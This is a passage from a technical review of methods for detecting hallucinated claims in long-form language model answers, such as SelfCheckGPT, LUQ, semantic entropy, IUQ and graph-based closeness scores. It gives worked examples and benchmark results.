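Chance accounts for most of the prompt version's score of 93.4, which is about three-quarters of the way from chance to a perfect score. On non-factual sentences, only the NLI and prompt versions beat a baseline that scores each sentence by the probability of GPT-3's least likely token. That baseline needs token probabilities but no repeated answers.

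The harder task was to find major errors in passages that were not wholly invented. This excluded 32 of the 238 passages, in which every sentence was a major error. Their 276 sentences were probably easy to catch, since a model that knows nothing about a person is likely to invent a different life each time. The other 206 passages had 1,632 sentences, of which 485 were major errors. On these sentences, the prompt version scored 53.2 against a chance level of 29.7, about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

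This task is also harder because minor errors no longer count as correct detections. A detector has to rank the 485 major errors above both the 516 accurate sentences and the 631 partly wrong ones. If it separated true from false perfectly but couldn't tell major errors from minor ones, its AUPRC would be only about 43. The prompt version did better than that, so its scores must also partly reflect how bad an error is. BERTScore, the weakest of the five at finding non-factual sentences, came second here, slightly ahead of NLI.

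Some of the mistakes come from the model making the comparison. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each checked every sentence against four repeated answers, and they gave the same verdict on about 82% of the sentence-answer pairs. The average sentence score in each passage had a correlation with the human labels of 0.73 when GPT-3 did the checking and 0.76 when ChatGPT did. Using 20 answers instead of four raised ChatGPT's correlation to 0.78, so changing the checking model helped slightly more than drawing five times as many answers.

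### Replacing the repeated answers with Wikipedia

Manakul and colleagues also tested how much a detector loses by relying on the model's own answers. They kept the comparisons the same but replaced the repeated answers with the real opening paragraph from WikiBio.

Using the real text barely changed how well the prompt version detected non-factual sentences, with AUPRC going from 93.4 to 93.6. The NLI version did slightly worse, falling from 92.5 to 91.2. The prompt version improved more on the harder task, from 53.2 to 65.3, and its score for recognising accurate sentences rose from 67.1 to 73.1. The word-count version got worse on all three measures because a single paragraph has too few words to count.

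GPT-3's other answers were therefore about as useful as a short reference text for finding false sentences in general, but less useful for finding the worst errors in partly accurate passages. A fuller reference text might have had a larger advantage, because an opening paragraph leaves out much of a person's life. A true sentence about a later job could fail the test because the paragraph doesn't mention that job.

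These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 got far more sentences wrong than right and the subjects were nearly all people. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the prompt comparison on the same biographies with GPT-4o as the checker. AUPRC was 94.0 for non-factual sentences and 74.1 for accurate ones, though the same approach was much worse at recognising correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) added a second test set of questions on varied subjects, in which only about 22% of the sentences were false. On that set, the prompt version scored 46.9 and the NLI version 32.6. The lower chance level explains part of the drop from the biography scores, so the raw figures from the two sets are not comparable.

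### LUQ and the move to whole answers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, adapted the NLI comparison to measure how uncertain a model is about a whole topic. For a sentence s and another answer r, LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) calculates

P(entail) = exp(z_e) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).

The program averages this over all the sentences in an answer and over all the other answers, which gives the model's confidence in that answer. It does the same for every answer, including the original. The uncertainty for the topic is 1 minus the average confidence.

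The LUQ researchers say they chose entailment because an answer that doesn't contradict a sentence may still be irrelevant to it. But LUQ's formula leaves out the neutral class, so its P(entail) is exactly 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's P(contradict). For one sentence of the original answer, the two scores therefore contain the same information. The methods differ in which answers they score, since LUQ averages over every answer and SelfCheckGPT scores only the original.

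That extra averaging helps somewhat in predicting the accuracy of a whole answer. Zhang and colleagues collected biographies from six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and compared each method's uncertainty with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. A good measure of uncertainty should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. LUQ's Pearson correlation was −0.60 for GPT-4 and −0.85 for Gemini, compared with −0.53 and −0.845 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version. LUQ had the stronger Pearson correlation for all six models, by between about 0.01 and 0.07, but SelfCheckGPT had the stronger rank correlation for two of them. A topic score can indicate that a biography is unreliable, but not which sentence is wrong.

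Two variants change the NLI model's input. LUQ-Atomic splits the answer into claims and checks each claim against the other answers. LUQ-Pair keeps whole sentences but compares each one with each sentence of another answer, then takes the highest entailment value. This is meant to give the NLI model a shorter text, since the biographies averaged more than 200 words. LUQ-Pair strengthened the correlation by 0.01 to 0.03 and LUQ-Atomic by 0.02 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison may favour LUQ-Atomic, because ChatGPT split the text for both LUQ-Atomic and the accuracy measure.

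LUQ-Pair needs many more comparisons, five times as many if every answer has five sentences. It may also miss support that is spread over two sentences, such as when one names the person and the next says "she" was born in 1931.

Taking the highest value also works badly with a score that only measures contradiction. Almost every answer has at least one sentence that is unrelated to the birth year and so doesn't contradict it. The highest value will therefore nearly always indicate no contradiction, even if another sentence in the same answer gives a different year. When Bouchard and colleagues tried this combination on topics such as mountains and chemical elements, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.50 for all five models, which is no better than chance.

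### What happens when the neutral class is ignored

The simplest alternative is to keep all three classes and use only the probability of entailment. Bouchard and colleagues call this claim-response entailment. If p_e(y_j, s) is the probability that repeated answer y_j entails claim s, the score from m repeated answers is

c(s) = [p_e(y_1, s) + p_e(y_2, s) + … + p_e(y_m, s)] / m.

If the NLI model were always certain, each probability would be 0 or 1 and the formula would give the support score, which is 0.6 for Leeds, 0.2 for 1931 and 1 for chemist. High values mean support, so 1 minus this score is comparable with the inconsistency scores in SelfCheckGPT.

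The formula ignores the neutral class, but it still gives a value to answers that don't address the claim. Suppose an answer doesn't mention a birth year and the NLI model assigns 0.95 to neutral, 0.04 to entailment and 0.01 to contradiction. After dropping neutral, the probability of contradiction is 0.01/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.2. If the two small values were swapped, it would be 0.8. The result depends on how the model happens to divide the last 5%, even though it assigns a 95% probability to neutral in both cases.

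The effect on the score for 1931 can be large. Suppose the NLI model assigns probabilities of 0.96 to entailment, 0.03 to neutral and 0.01 to contradiction for the answer that supports the year, and 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95 for each of the two answers that give another year. The table shows the year's inconsistency score for each way of dividing the remaining 5% for the two answers that don't mention the year.

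| How the score treats the three classes | Silent answers lean towards entailment | Silent answers lean towards contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of contradiction, all classes kept | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Average probability of contradiction, neutral dropped | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 1 minus average probability of entailment, all classes kept | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The scores that keep all three classes stay close to the 0.4 and 0.8 from the hand count. The score that drops neutral can fall almost anywhere between those two values. With a cut-off of 0.5, that score would flag the year in one case and pass it in the other.

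Muhammed and colleagues treat neutral as indicating a minor error, between entailment for accurate sentences and contradiction for major errors. If neutral counts as 0.5, as in the labels for GPT-3's biographies, 1931 gets (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/5, or 0.6. This is at least stable, but it confuses uncertainty about whether a claim is true with how serious an error is. A neutral result means that one text doesn't settle whether another is true, so it could apply equally to a small mistake and a completely invented career.

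When Bouchard and colleagues tested claims from newer models, plain entailment had a higher AUROC than both alternatives in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, it reached 0.79, compared with 0.77 when they left out the neutral class and 0.72 when they counted only contradictions. Plain entailment is also equivalent to the simplest graph score, which counts how many answers are linked to a claim.

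### Why an omission can be evidence

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports a more direct test of omissions, which compared two scores. The first was the ordinary support score. The second left out answers that don't mention the claim and divided the number of supporting answers by the number that either support or conflict with it. For 1931, these scores are 1/5 and 1/3.

For biographies by Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, AUROC was 0.83 when silent answers counted against a claim and 0.64 when they were left out. Leaving them out lowered AUROC by 0.17 to 0.19 across all three small models and all three sets of prompts in the test. Bouchard and colleagues found a much smaller gap from dropping the neutral class. A likely reason is that their formula still gives silent answers some value, so it keeps part of the information that this test threw away.

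Omissions can greatly affect a claim's score. Suppose the original answer also says that the chemist won a university medal in 1962. One repeated answer mentions the medal and the other four don't. None of them contradicts it, because people rarely write that someone did not win a particular medal. If the score ignores omissions, the medal gets 1/1 and looks safer than the birth year. Counting all five answers gives it 0.2. If no repeated answer mentioned the medal, the score that ignores omissions would be undefined, because it would divide zero by zero.

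Contradictions mostly show up in details that nearly every answer includes, such as a date of birth. Invented awards, books and jobs are often extra details that the model may not repeat in other answers, and this lack of repetition may be the only sign that something is wrong.

The drawback is that repeated answers also omit true details. The medal may be real but too minor for most answers to include. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* divides each answer into five parts and finds that scores from repeated answers are lowest in the middle. It suggests that answers tend to open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which other answers repeat, while the middle covers particular events that vary from answer to answer. A low score there may partly reflect which events the answer covers.

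A more detailed prompt probably makes omissions more informative, at least for the details it asks for. Zhang and colleagues asked for a biography that begins with the person's birth and goes on to education, career milestones and awards. An answer without a birth year is more suspicious after that prompt than after "Tell me about her".

An omission is also weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction. If two answers give different birth years, at least one of them is wrong, but if only one of them mentions a medal, both may be correct. The support score doesn't show this difference, because 1931 and the medal both get 0.2. A tool could instead show how many answers support, contradict or omit each claim. One answer supports the year, two contradict it and two omit it, while one supports the medal, none contradict it and four omit it. Someone checking the text would then know that the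 model gave at least one wrong birth year and that the medal needs an outside source.

### Scoring claims instead of whole sentences

The sentence about the chemist gets the same scores as the birth year it states. Only the first of the five repeated answers supports the whole sentence, and two contradict some part of it, so its inconsistency is 0.8 if every answer that fails to support it counts and 0.4 if only contradictions count. Scoring the sentence as a whole therefore also casts doubt on "chemist", even though all five answers support it.

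Sawczyn and colleagues compared scoring facts directly with scoring them through the sentences that contain them, using GPT-3's biographies. They extracted 5,488 facts as triples and had GPT-4o label each one by checking whether the person's Wikipedia biography supported it. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to check every fact against each repeated answer, which gave an AUPRC of 93.4 for finding unsupported facts, against a chance level of 65.8. When they instead gave each fact the average score of the sentences containing it, using SelfCheckGPT's prompt version, AUPRC was 86.2.

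They also extracted triples from the repeated answers and counted exact matches, which reached 88.0. Exact matching is stricter than asking whether a text supports a fact, because triples from two answers, such as "trained as a chemist" and "studied chemistry", may differ even though the meaning is almost the same.

Scoring facts was no better than scoring whole sentences at detecting false sentences in these biographies. Sawczyn and colleagues scored each sentence by either the average inconsistency of its facts or the highest. For the chemist, counting every lack of support, the average is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or 0.4, and the highest is 0.8. Because one false fact makes a sentence false, the highest worked better, with an AUPRC of 92.5 against 91.0 for the average. But checking whole sentences with the same Llama model reached 93.6. On this dataset, the benefit of splitting a sentence was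 finding which part was wrong.

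## Scoring a claim by asking the model new questions about it

A support score depends on what the repeated answers mention. If most of them leave out a chemist's birthplace, the score is low even when the model would answer correctly if asked where she was born. A detector can avoid this by asking the model directly. It turns the claim "She was born in Leeds" into the question "Where was she born?", draws several short answers and measures how much they differ. Farquhar and colleagues do this with semantic entropy. They first apply it to single questions, then extend it to whole paragraphs by writing new questions about each claim.

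### How semantic entropy works

The simplest entropy measure for a language model, naive entropy, counts every wording as a separate alternative. It is misleadingly high for a model that is sure of the birthplace but sometimes writes "Leeds" and sometimes "She was born in Leeds". Semantic entropy counts these as one alternative. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, each time with a different random seed.
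2. A program sorts the answers into groups by comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. The program adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, then divides by the total so that the groups' shares sum to 1.
4. It adds up −P ln P over the groups, where P is a group's share.

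The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers would count for much less than short ones. Farquhar and colleagues compensate by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification but has had some success in practice.

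The discrete version is the plugin estimate, which uses each group's share of the answers as its probability, so it needs no token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues developed it because GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable at the time, and they found that it worked about as well as the standard version.

Take the claim that the chemist was born in Leeds, and suppose that three new answers to the question give Leeds, York and Hull. Together with the original claim, there are two answers for Leeds and one for each of the other cities, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The discrete semantic entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 1.386, or 1.04 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). Four answers allow only five different values:

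| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| 2, 2 | 0.69 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |

Weighting the answers by their token probabilities can change the result. Suppose the four answers are "Leeds", "She was born in Leeds", "York" and "Hull", with length-adjusted probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The two Leeds answers then have a combined share of 0.75, and York and Hull have 0.125 each, which lowers the entropy to 0.74. Counting the two wordings of Leeds as different answers would raise it to 1.21.

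Entropy does not depend on which group contains the original claim. If the biography gives York and all three new answers give Leeds, the answers form groups of three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. It is also 0.56 if the biography gives Leeds and two of the three new answers agree. The share of new answers that support the claim is zero in the first case and two-thirds in the second. Semantic entropy therefore measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, which is not quite the same as how doubtful a particular claim is.

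The result also depends on whether the program groups the answers sensibly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The program put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues report the opposite mistake, in which the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, although only the brain is correct. They recommend checking real examples before relying on the method.

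### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The models answered 400 questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches and elementary maths problems. The researchers left out the reference passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question, each model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1 for GPT-4 to grade, and ten more at a temperature of 1 to measure the entropy.

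The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to its answer being true after seeing its other answers | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of the answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

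Semantic entropy scored about 0.10 higher than naive entropy because it compares meanings instead of wordings. Its scores were between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It needed no labelled examples, whereas embedding regression learned from graded answers and P(True) had up to 20 labelled examples in its prompt. The test counted all wrong answers, including consistent errors that semantic entropy can't be expected to find, so the researchers consider these figures a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

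These results are from 2024, and the method can do much worse on other models. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) includes the same five datasets. For one model in that paper, the discrete version's AUROC was 0.76 on the trivia questions (TriviaQA), but only 0.59 on the biomedical questions and 0.56 on the Google searches. It averaged 0.64 over the five datasets, and the version with token probabilities averaged 0.59. Differences in prompts or grading could explain part of the gap from 0.790.

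### Turning a paragraph into questions

A biography contains many claims, and no single question leads to all of them. Farquhar and colleagues found that it doesn't work to have the model rewrite each sentence several times from the text before it and calculate the entropy of the new sentences, because they are often about different things. After the chemist's birth, one version might continue with her family and another with her profession. These sentences don't entail each other, so they form separate groups and the entropy is high, even if the model would state every fact correctly and varies only in which one it mentions first.

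Writing questions keeps the subject fixed. Their procedure for a paragraph is as follows:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model gives three new answers to each question, in as few words as possible.
4. A program calculates the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim.
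5. It averages the entropy over the six questions to get the claim's score.

The instructions for writing the questions forbid yes-or-no questions and specific facts from the claim, since a question like "Was she born in Leeds?" would give away the answer. The model receives the request twice and writes three questions each time, because a single set sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim. The method compares the new answers with the original claim as well as with each other, so that the entropy rises if they are about something else.

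A full claim and a one-word answer rarely entail each other, so the program puts them in the same group if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so a question gets the maximum entropy if more than half of its answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Without this rule, three matching refusals would form one group and the original claim another, giving an entropy of only 0.56.

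Farquhar and colleagues identify badly targeted questions as the main source of errors. Suppose four of the six questions ask for the chemist's city of birth, and the answers to each have an entropy of 1.04. The other two ask for the country, and the model always answers England. Those answers have zero entropy, since Leeds, York and Hull are all in England, and they lower the average to 0.69. The claim then looks less likely to be confabulated, even though the model is just as unsure about the city.

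The procedure also needs many calls to a language model. Each claim takes 20 calls, two to generate questions and 18 to answer them, so a biography with seven claims needs about 140. Drawing ten repeated biographies takes ten calls, however many claims there are. To reduce the number of calls, other researchers have trained small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal states.

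### The FactualBio test

To test the procedure, Farquhar and colleagues created FactualBio, a set of 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. They picked people who have a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere, so that the model would know some facts and invent others. GPT-4 extracted 150 claims from the biographies, and the researchers checked each one by hand and found 45 to be false.

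Discrete semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than two simpler methods. In the first, GPT-4 was shown the text so far and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. In the second, a version of P(True), GPT-4 was shown a question, the new answers and the original answer, and was asked ten times whether the original was true. The score was the share of yes replies. Semantic entropy was also the best method for choosing which claims to remove, as long as the user removed no more than about 20% of them. When more were removed, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

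Farquhar and colleagues published the AUROC results as a bar chart without exact values. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, a version of semantic uncertainty modified for long texts. The benchmark site Wizwand lists an AUROC of 0.729 on FactualBio for that paper.

FactualBio is too small to distinguish between methods with similar scores. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of around 0.75 has a standard error of nearly 0.05, even if the claims are independent. Claims about the same person probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

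### Questions with several right answers

The procedure assumes that a model that has learned the facts will give the same answer each time. That holds for a birthplace, but many questions have more than one right answer. Bouchard and colleagues illustrate this with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several right answers because she is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. If the answer in the original claim is "actor" and the new answers are "comedian", "writer" and "presenter", the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four answers, although all four are true.

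Other questions about the same claim don't work either. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the claim it is supposed to test, so a model may simply agree.

Splitting the text so finely causes the difficulty. The original sentence listed all five professions, which is the only complete answer to the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" Longer answers bring a smaller problem. If one answer lists comedian and actress and another lists comedian and presenter, neither entails the other, so a program would still put two true answers in separate groups.

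Bouchard and colleagues tested question-based scores on claims and sentences from newer models. The table gives the AUROC they got when they measured the answers by semantic entropy.

| Model | Biographies, claims | Biographies, sentences | Other topics, claims | Other topics, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
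| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Scoring sentences worked better than scoring claims in all ten comparisons. With support scores, claims did better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.68 for sentences in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. The advantage of sentences here fits the Katherine Ryan explanation, because a whole sentence gives the question writer more information. It may also be partly due to the researchers asking two questions about each sentence but only one about each claim.

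### Why the earlier test may have gone better

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the size of the units also explains why Farquhar and colleagues got better results. Farquhar and colleagues used less strict instructions for splitting a text, which produced what Bouchard and colleagues call factoids. A factoid can contain several of the smallest claims. The FactualBio biographies have about 440 characters and seven claims each, so they probably have around two claims per sentence, compared with four to five in Bouchard and colleagues' work. Questions about a unit such as "She was born in Leeds in 1931" are more likely to have one right answer than questions about "She was a chemist".

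The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. Farquhar and colleagues averaged over six questions, which reduced the effect of any one bad question. They also included the original claim among the answers. Bouchard and colleagues compared the first answer to each question with five more and left out the original claim. If a biography gives York as the birthplace and the model answers Leeds all six times, the answers agree perfectly and the false claim gets the best possible score. With the claim included, the entropy would be above zero.

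The models, people and grading were different too, and FactualBio is small. A study would have to vary only the size of the units to show how much it matters. Bouchard and colleagues tested only sentences and the smallest claims, and they recommend trying sizes in between. With larger units, though, a false year and a true city would again share one score.

### When a false premise spreads through a biography

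Direct questions can also reveal errors that comparing repeated biographies misses. If a biography opens with the wrong profession, the model tends to add an education, an employer and awards to match, which Li and colleagues call snowballing. When several biographies open with the same mistake, they may also share some of the invented details, and a support score will count these as agreement.

The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues is only partly protected against this, because it shows the model the biography so far before each question. A model that has just read that someone is an architect is likely to answer a question about awards with an architecture prize. In *IUQ* (interrogative uncertainty quantification), Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) instead ask the questions in a separate session, without the biography.

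The method starts with five biographies and splits each one into claims. For every claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers each of them three times. The same model then estimates what percentage of the biography, up to and including the claim, contradicts the answers. If X is the average of these estimates for claim c_i, as a fraction between 0 and 1, the claim's faithfulness is

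F(c_i) = 1 − X.

Faithfulness here means agreement with what the model answers when questioned separately, so a faithful claim can still be false.

An early contradiction also casts doubt on later claims. IUQ therefore gives each claim a weight that adds up the unfaithfulness of that claim and all the claims before it, with less influence from those further back:

W(c_i) = [1 − F(c_i)] + [1 − F(c_(i−1))] e^(−λ) + [1 − F(c_(i−2))] e^(−2λ) + …

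The sum runs back to the first claim, and λ sets how quickly the influence fades. The last component is the support score S(c_i), which is normally at least 0.2 because the biography that contains the claim counts as one of the five.

In an example from Fan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect in three of five biographies, so this false claim had a support score of 0.6. In one biography, the model also invented an architecture firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 claims were false. When the model was asked his profession in a separate session, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradiction at 0.5 for the first answer and 1 for each of the other two, which gives a faithfulness of 1 − 2.5/3, or 0.17.

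The next claim, that Byrne was a pioneer of green building, had a faithfulness of 0.40. With λ set to 0.5 for illustration, the first claim has a weight of 0.83 and the second has a weight of 0.60 + 0.83 × 0.61 = 1.10. The second claim therefore has more weight against it than the first, although the answers about it were less contradictory.

The example also shows some weaknesses. "Civil engineer" is wrong too, so the questions revealed that the model was unsure but didn't get it to give the correct answer. The rating of 0.5 for "architect" looks like a mistake, since that answer doesn't contradict the claim that he is an Irish architect. With a rating of zero, the faithfulness would have been 0.33.

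Another false claim was that Byrne won a "President's Award of Excellence in Architecture". The new answers named different architecture medals, but these hardly contradicted the biography because a person can win several awards, so the claim's faithfulness was 0.72. IUQ handles the Katherine Ryan problem better than semantic entropy does because it doesn't count different true answers against a claim. For the same reason, it can miss a false claim when the model invents a different award each time. The support score still gave a reason to doubt the Byrne claim, because none of the other four biographies mentioned the award.

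Fan and colleagues print the final formula for a claim's uncertainty as

U(c_i) = S(c_i) × W(c_i).

The printed formula conflicts with the researchers' description of the method, in which contradictions reduce the confidence that a claim gets from its support. Taken literally, the formula makes a claim more uncertain as its support increases. If two claims had the same weight, the one found in all five biographies would be scored as more uncertain than the one found in a single biography. The formula probably contains an error, and anyone reproducing the results should check it against the published code.

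### Tests of IUQ

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, on 50 people and 50 subjects from LongFact, a collection of questions on topics such as the Watts riots and the Kepler space telescope. GPT-4o graded the claims against Wikipedia. For GPT-4o's own answers, the method produced 20,387 questions and 61,161 short answers from 9,035 claims.

They also ran a version that looked for contradictions with the claims after the tested one instead of those before it. If models invent details to fit what they have already written, the earlier claims should be more informative than the later ones. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models.

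| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Support score alone | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| With questions, checked against later claims | 0.846 | 0.731 |
| With questions, checked against the claim and earlier ones (IUQ) | 0.864 | 0.740 |

IUQ improved on the support score for every model on both sets. For biographies, the gain was largest for Gemma 3, from 0.820 to 0.867, and smallest for GPT-4o, from 0.732 to 0.748. GPT-4o's answers also had the fewest contradictions. Their average faithfulness on biographies was 0.93, compared with 0.70 for Gemma 3, so the method had fewer contradictions to use.

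The reversed version still achieved over 40% of the gain, so much of the benefit comes from finding contradictions anywhere in the text. Fan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this version that the direction of the check is essential. But IUQ also checks the answers against the claim itself as well as the earlier text, while the reversed version leaves the claim out, so it could do worse simply because it misses direct contradictions of the claim.

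Another test removed the part of the formula that passes doubt on to later claims. For biographies, the support score alone averaged 0.825 across the four models in this test. Adding the questions raised the average to 0.849, and also passing doubt on to later claims raised it to 0.856. The questions accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, and the proportion was similar on LongFact.

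The questions are less useful without the support score. When Fan and colleagues scored claims only by the token-level entropy of the short answers, the average AUROC was 0.705 for biographies and 0.600 for LongFact. This measure depends on wording rather than meaning, so it may understate how useful the answers are.

The researchers report that IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than a simpler method that compares claims with repeated answers. Their total for the simpler method includes nearly 100,000 tokens for grading claims against Wikipedia, which a user without a reference text would not do. Without grading, the simpler method uses about 140,000 tokens per topic, and IUQ's questioning adds about 114,000, or 81%. Most of the extra tokens go into checking for contradictions, because the model has to reread the earlier claims each time.

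## Scoring claims by their links to other claims

IUQ lowers a claim's score when the claims before it look doubtful. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) also judge a claim partly by the other claims, but without asking the model new questions about it. They build a graph that links each answer to the claims it supports, then score each claim by its position in the graph. This can distinguish claims with the same support score, such as two details that each appear in only one answer.

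### Building the graph

The same language model carries out every step:

1. It writes one answer at temperature 0 and either four or nine more at temperature 1.
2. It splits five of these answers into claims.
3. It merges the five lists, going through them in turn and adding only claims that the merged list doesn't already cover.
4. It checks every claim against every answer. If the answer supports the claim, a link joins the two.

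Each link joins a claim to an answer, never two claims or two answers, so the graph is bipartite. A claim's degree centrality is the number of links it has, and dividing that by the number of answers gives the plain support score.

The merged list can depend on the order of the answers. If the first answer contains "born in Leeds in 1931" and the second contains "born in Leeds", the model should drop the shorter claim as already covered. In the opposite order, it should keep both. The extra claim changes the graph, which can change the other claims' scores.

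### Closeness centrality

The distance between two points in a graph is the smallest number of links on a path from one to the other. Closeness centrality uses a claim's distances to all the other claims and answers. If the graph has N points in total, the closeness of claim v is

C(v) = (N − 1) / (sum of the distances from v to the other N − 1 points).

Claims near the centre of the graph get high values, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign that they are true.

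Suppose three answers describe the same woman. Claim A is that she was born in Leeds, B that she trained as a chemist, C that she won a medal for research on dyes, and D that she designed a town hall. The first answer contains A, B and C, the second A and B, and the third A and D. The four claims and three answers make seven points, so each claim has distances to six others.

| Claim | Support score | Distances to answers 1, 2 and 3 | Distances to the other claims | Sum | Closeness |
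|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Leeds) | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 0.67 |
| B (chemist) | 0.67 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 4 | 13 | 0.46 |
| C (medal) | 0.33 | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 4 | 15 | 0.40 |
| D (town hall) | 0.33 | 3, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 4 | 17 | 0.35 |

The medal and the town hall each appear once, so they have equal support. The medal has higher closeness because it appears beside both of the repeated claims, A and B, while the town hall appears only beside A.

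Sometimes an answer shares no claims with the rest, for example because it describes a different person, so no path connects its claims to the other answers. Jiang and colleagues use a standard correction that multiplies a claim's closeness within its connected part of the graph by the share of the graph's other points it can reach. Suppose a graph of 30 points includes one stray answer with three claims. Each claim has a closeness of 3/5, or 0.6, within its own part, but it can reach only 3 of the other 29 points, so its final score is 0.06. The formula printed in the paper would raise the scores of isolated claims, but the researchers used the NetworkX software package, whose function lowers them.

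### When closeness is good evidence

The formula becomes simpler if every two answers share at least one claim, as answers about the same person usually do. Every claim is then at most three links from any answer and at most four from any other claim. Within one topic, closeness ranks each claim by the number of answers that support it plus the number of other claims that appear with it in at least one answer. This sum is 1 + 2 for the medal and 1 + 1 for the town hall.

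In such a graph, the number of times the neighbouring claims are repeated does not matter. The medal would still rank above the town hall if "chemist" appeared only in the first answer. Closeness therefore favours claims from long answers. Suppose the first two answers contain only "Leeds" and "chemist", and the third contains "Leeds" and four invented details. Each invented detail has a closeness of 0.42, while "chemist" has 0.35 even though it appears in twice as many answers.

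Comparisons between topics make more sense. Suppose five answers about a well-known person all contain the same 19 claims, and one adds a detail. Five answers about an obscure person share only one claim, and each adds 19 of its own. A detail that appears once has a support score of 0.2 in both cases, but its closeness is 0.47 for the well-known person and 0.28 for the obscure one. This is reasonable because such a detail is more likely to be true when the model's answers otherwise agree than when almost everything in them varies.

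Closeness works badly when several answers share the same false premise. If the woman with the dye medal was really an architect, the model could have given the same three answers. "Chemist" and the medal would then be false and the town hall true, but the town hall would still rank last. Closeness can raise the score of a false profession more than the scores of the false details, because each answer that repeats the profession may add different invented details alongside it.

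### Results on FActScore and PopQA

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. They chose 100 people from FActScore and 100 subjects from PopQA, a set of questions on varied topics, and asked the models to write a paragraph of facts about each. This gave over 2,000 claims on average for each combination of model and dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the claims using Wikipedia, and the researchers excluded subjective ones.

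The table shows the results with ten answers. AUPRC here measures how well each score finds false claims.

| Dataset and model | AUROC, support | AUROC, closeness | AUPRC, support | AUPRC, closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, GPT-3.5 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.756 | 0.859 |
| FActScore, GPT-4 | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.708 | 0.751 |
| FActScore, Llama 3 70B | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.761 | 0.850 |
| PopQA, GPT-3.5 | 0.789 | 0.809 | 0.721 | 0.774 |
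| PopQA, GPT-4 | 0.771 | 0.800 | 0.572 | 0.693 |
| PopQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.652 | 0.713 |

Closeness raised AUROC by 0.016 to 0.046 and AUPRC by 0.043 to 0.121 across all rows. Closeness with five answers also had a higher AUROC than plain support with ten for every model on both datasets.

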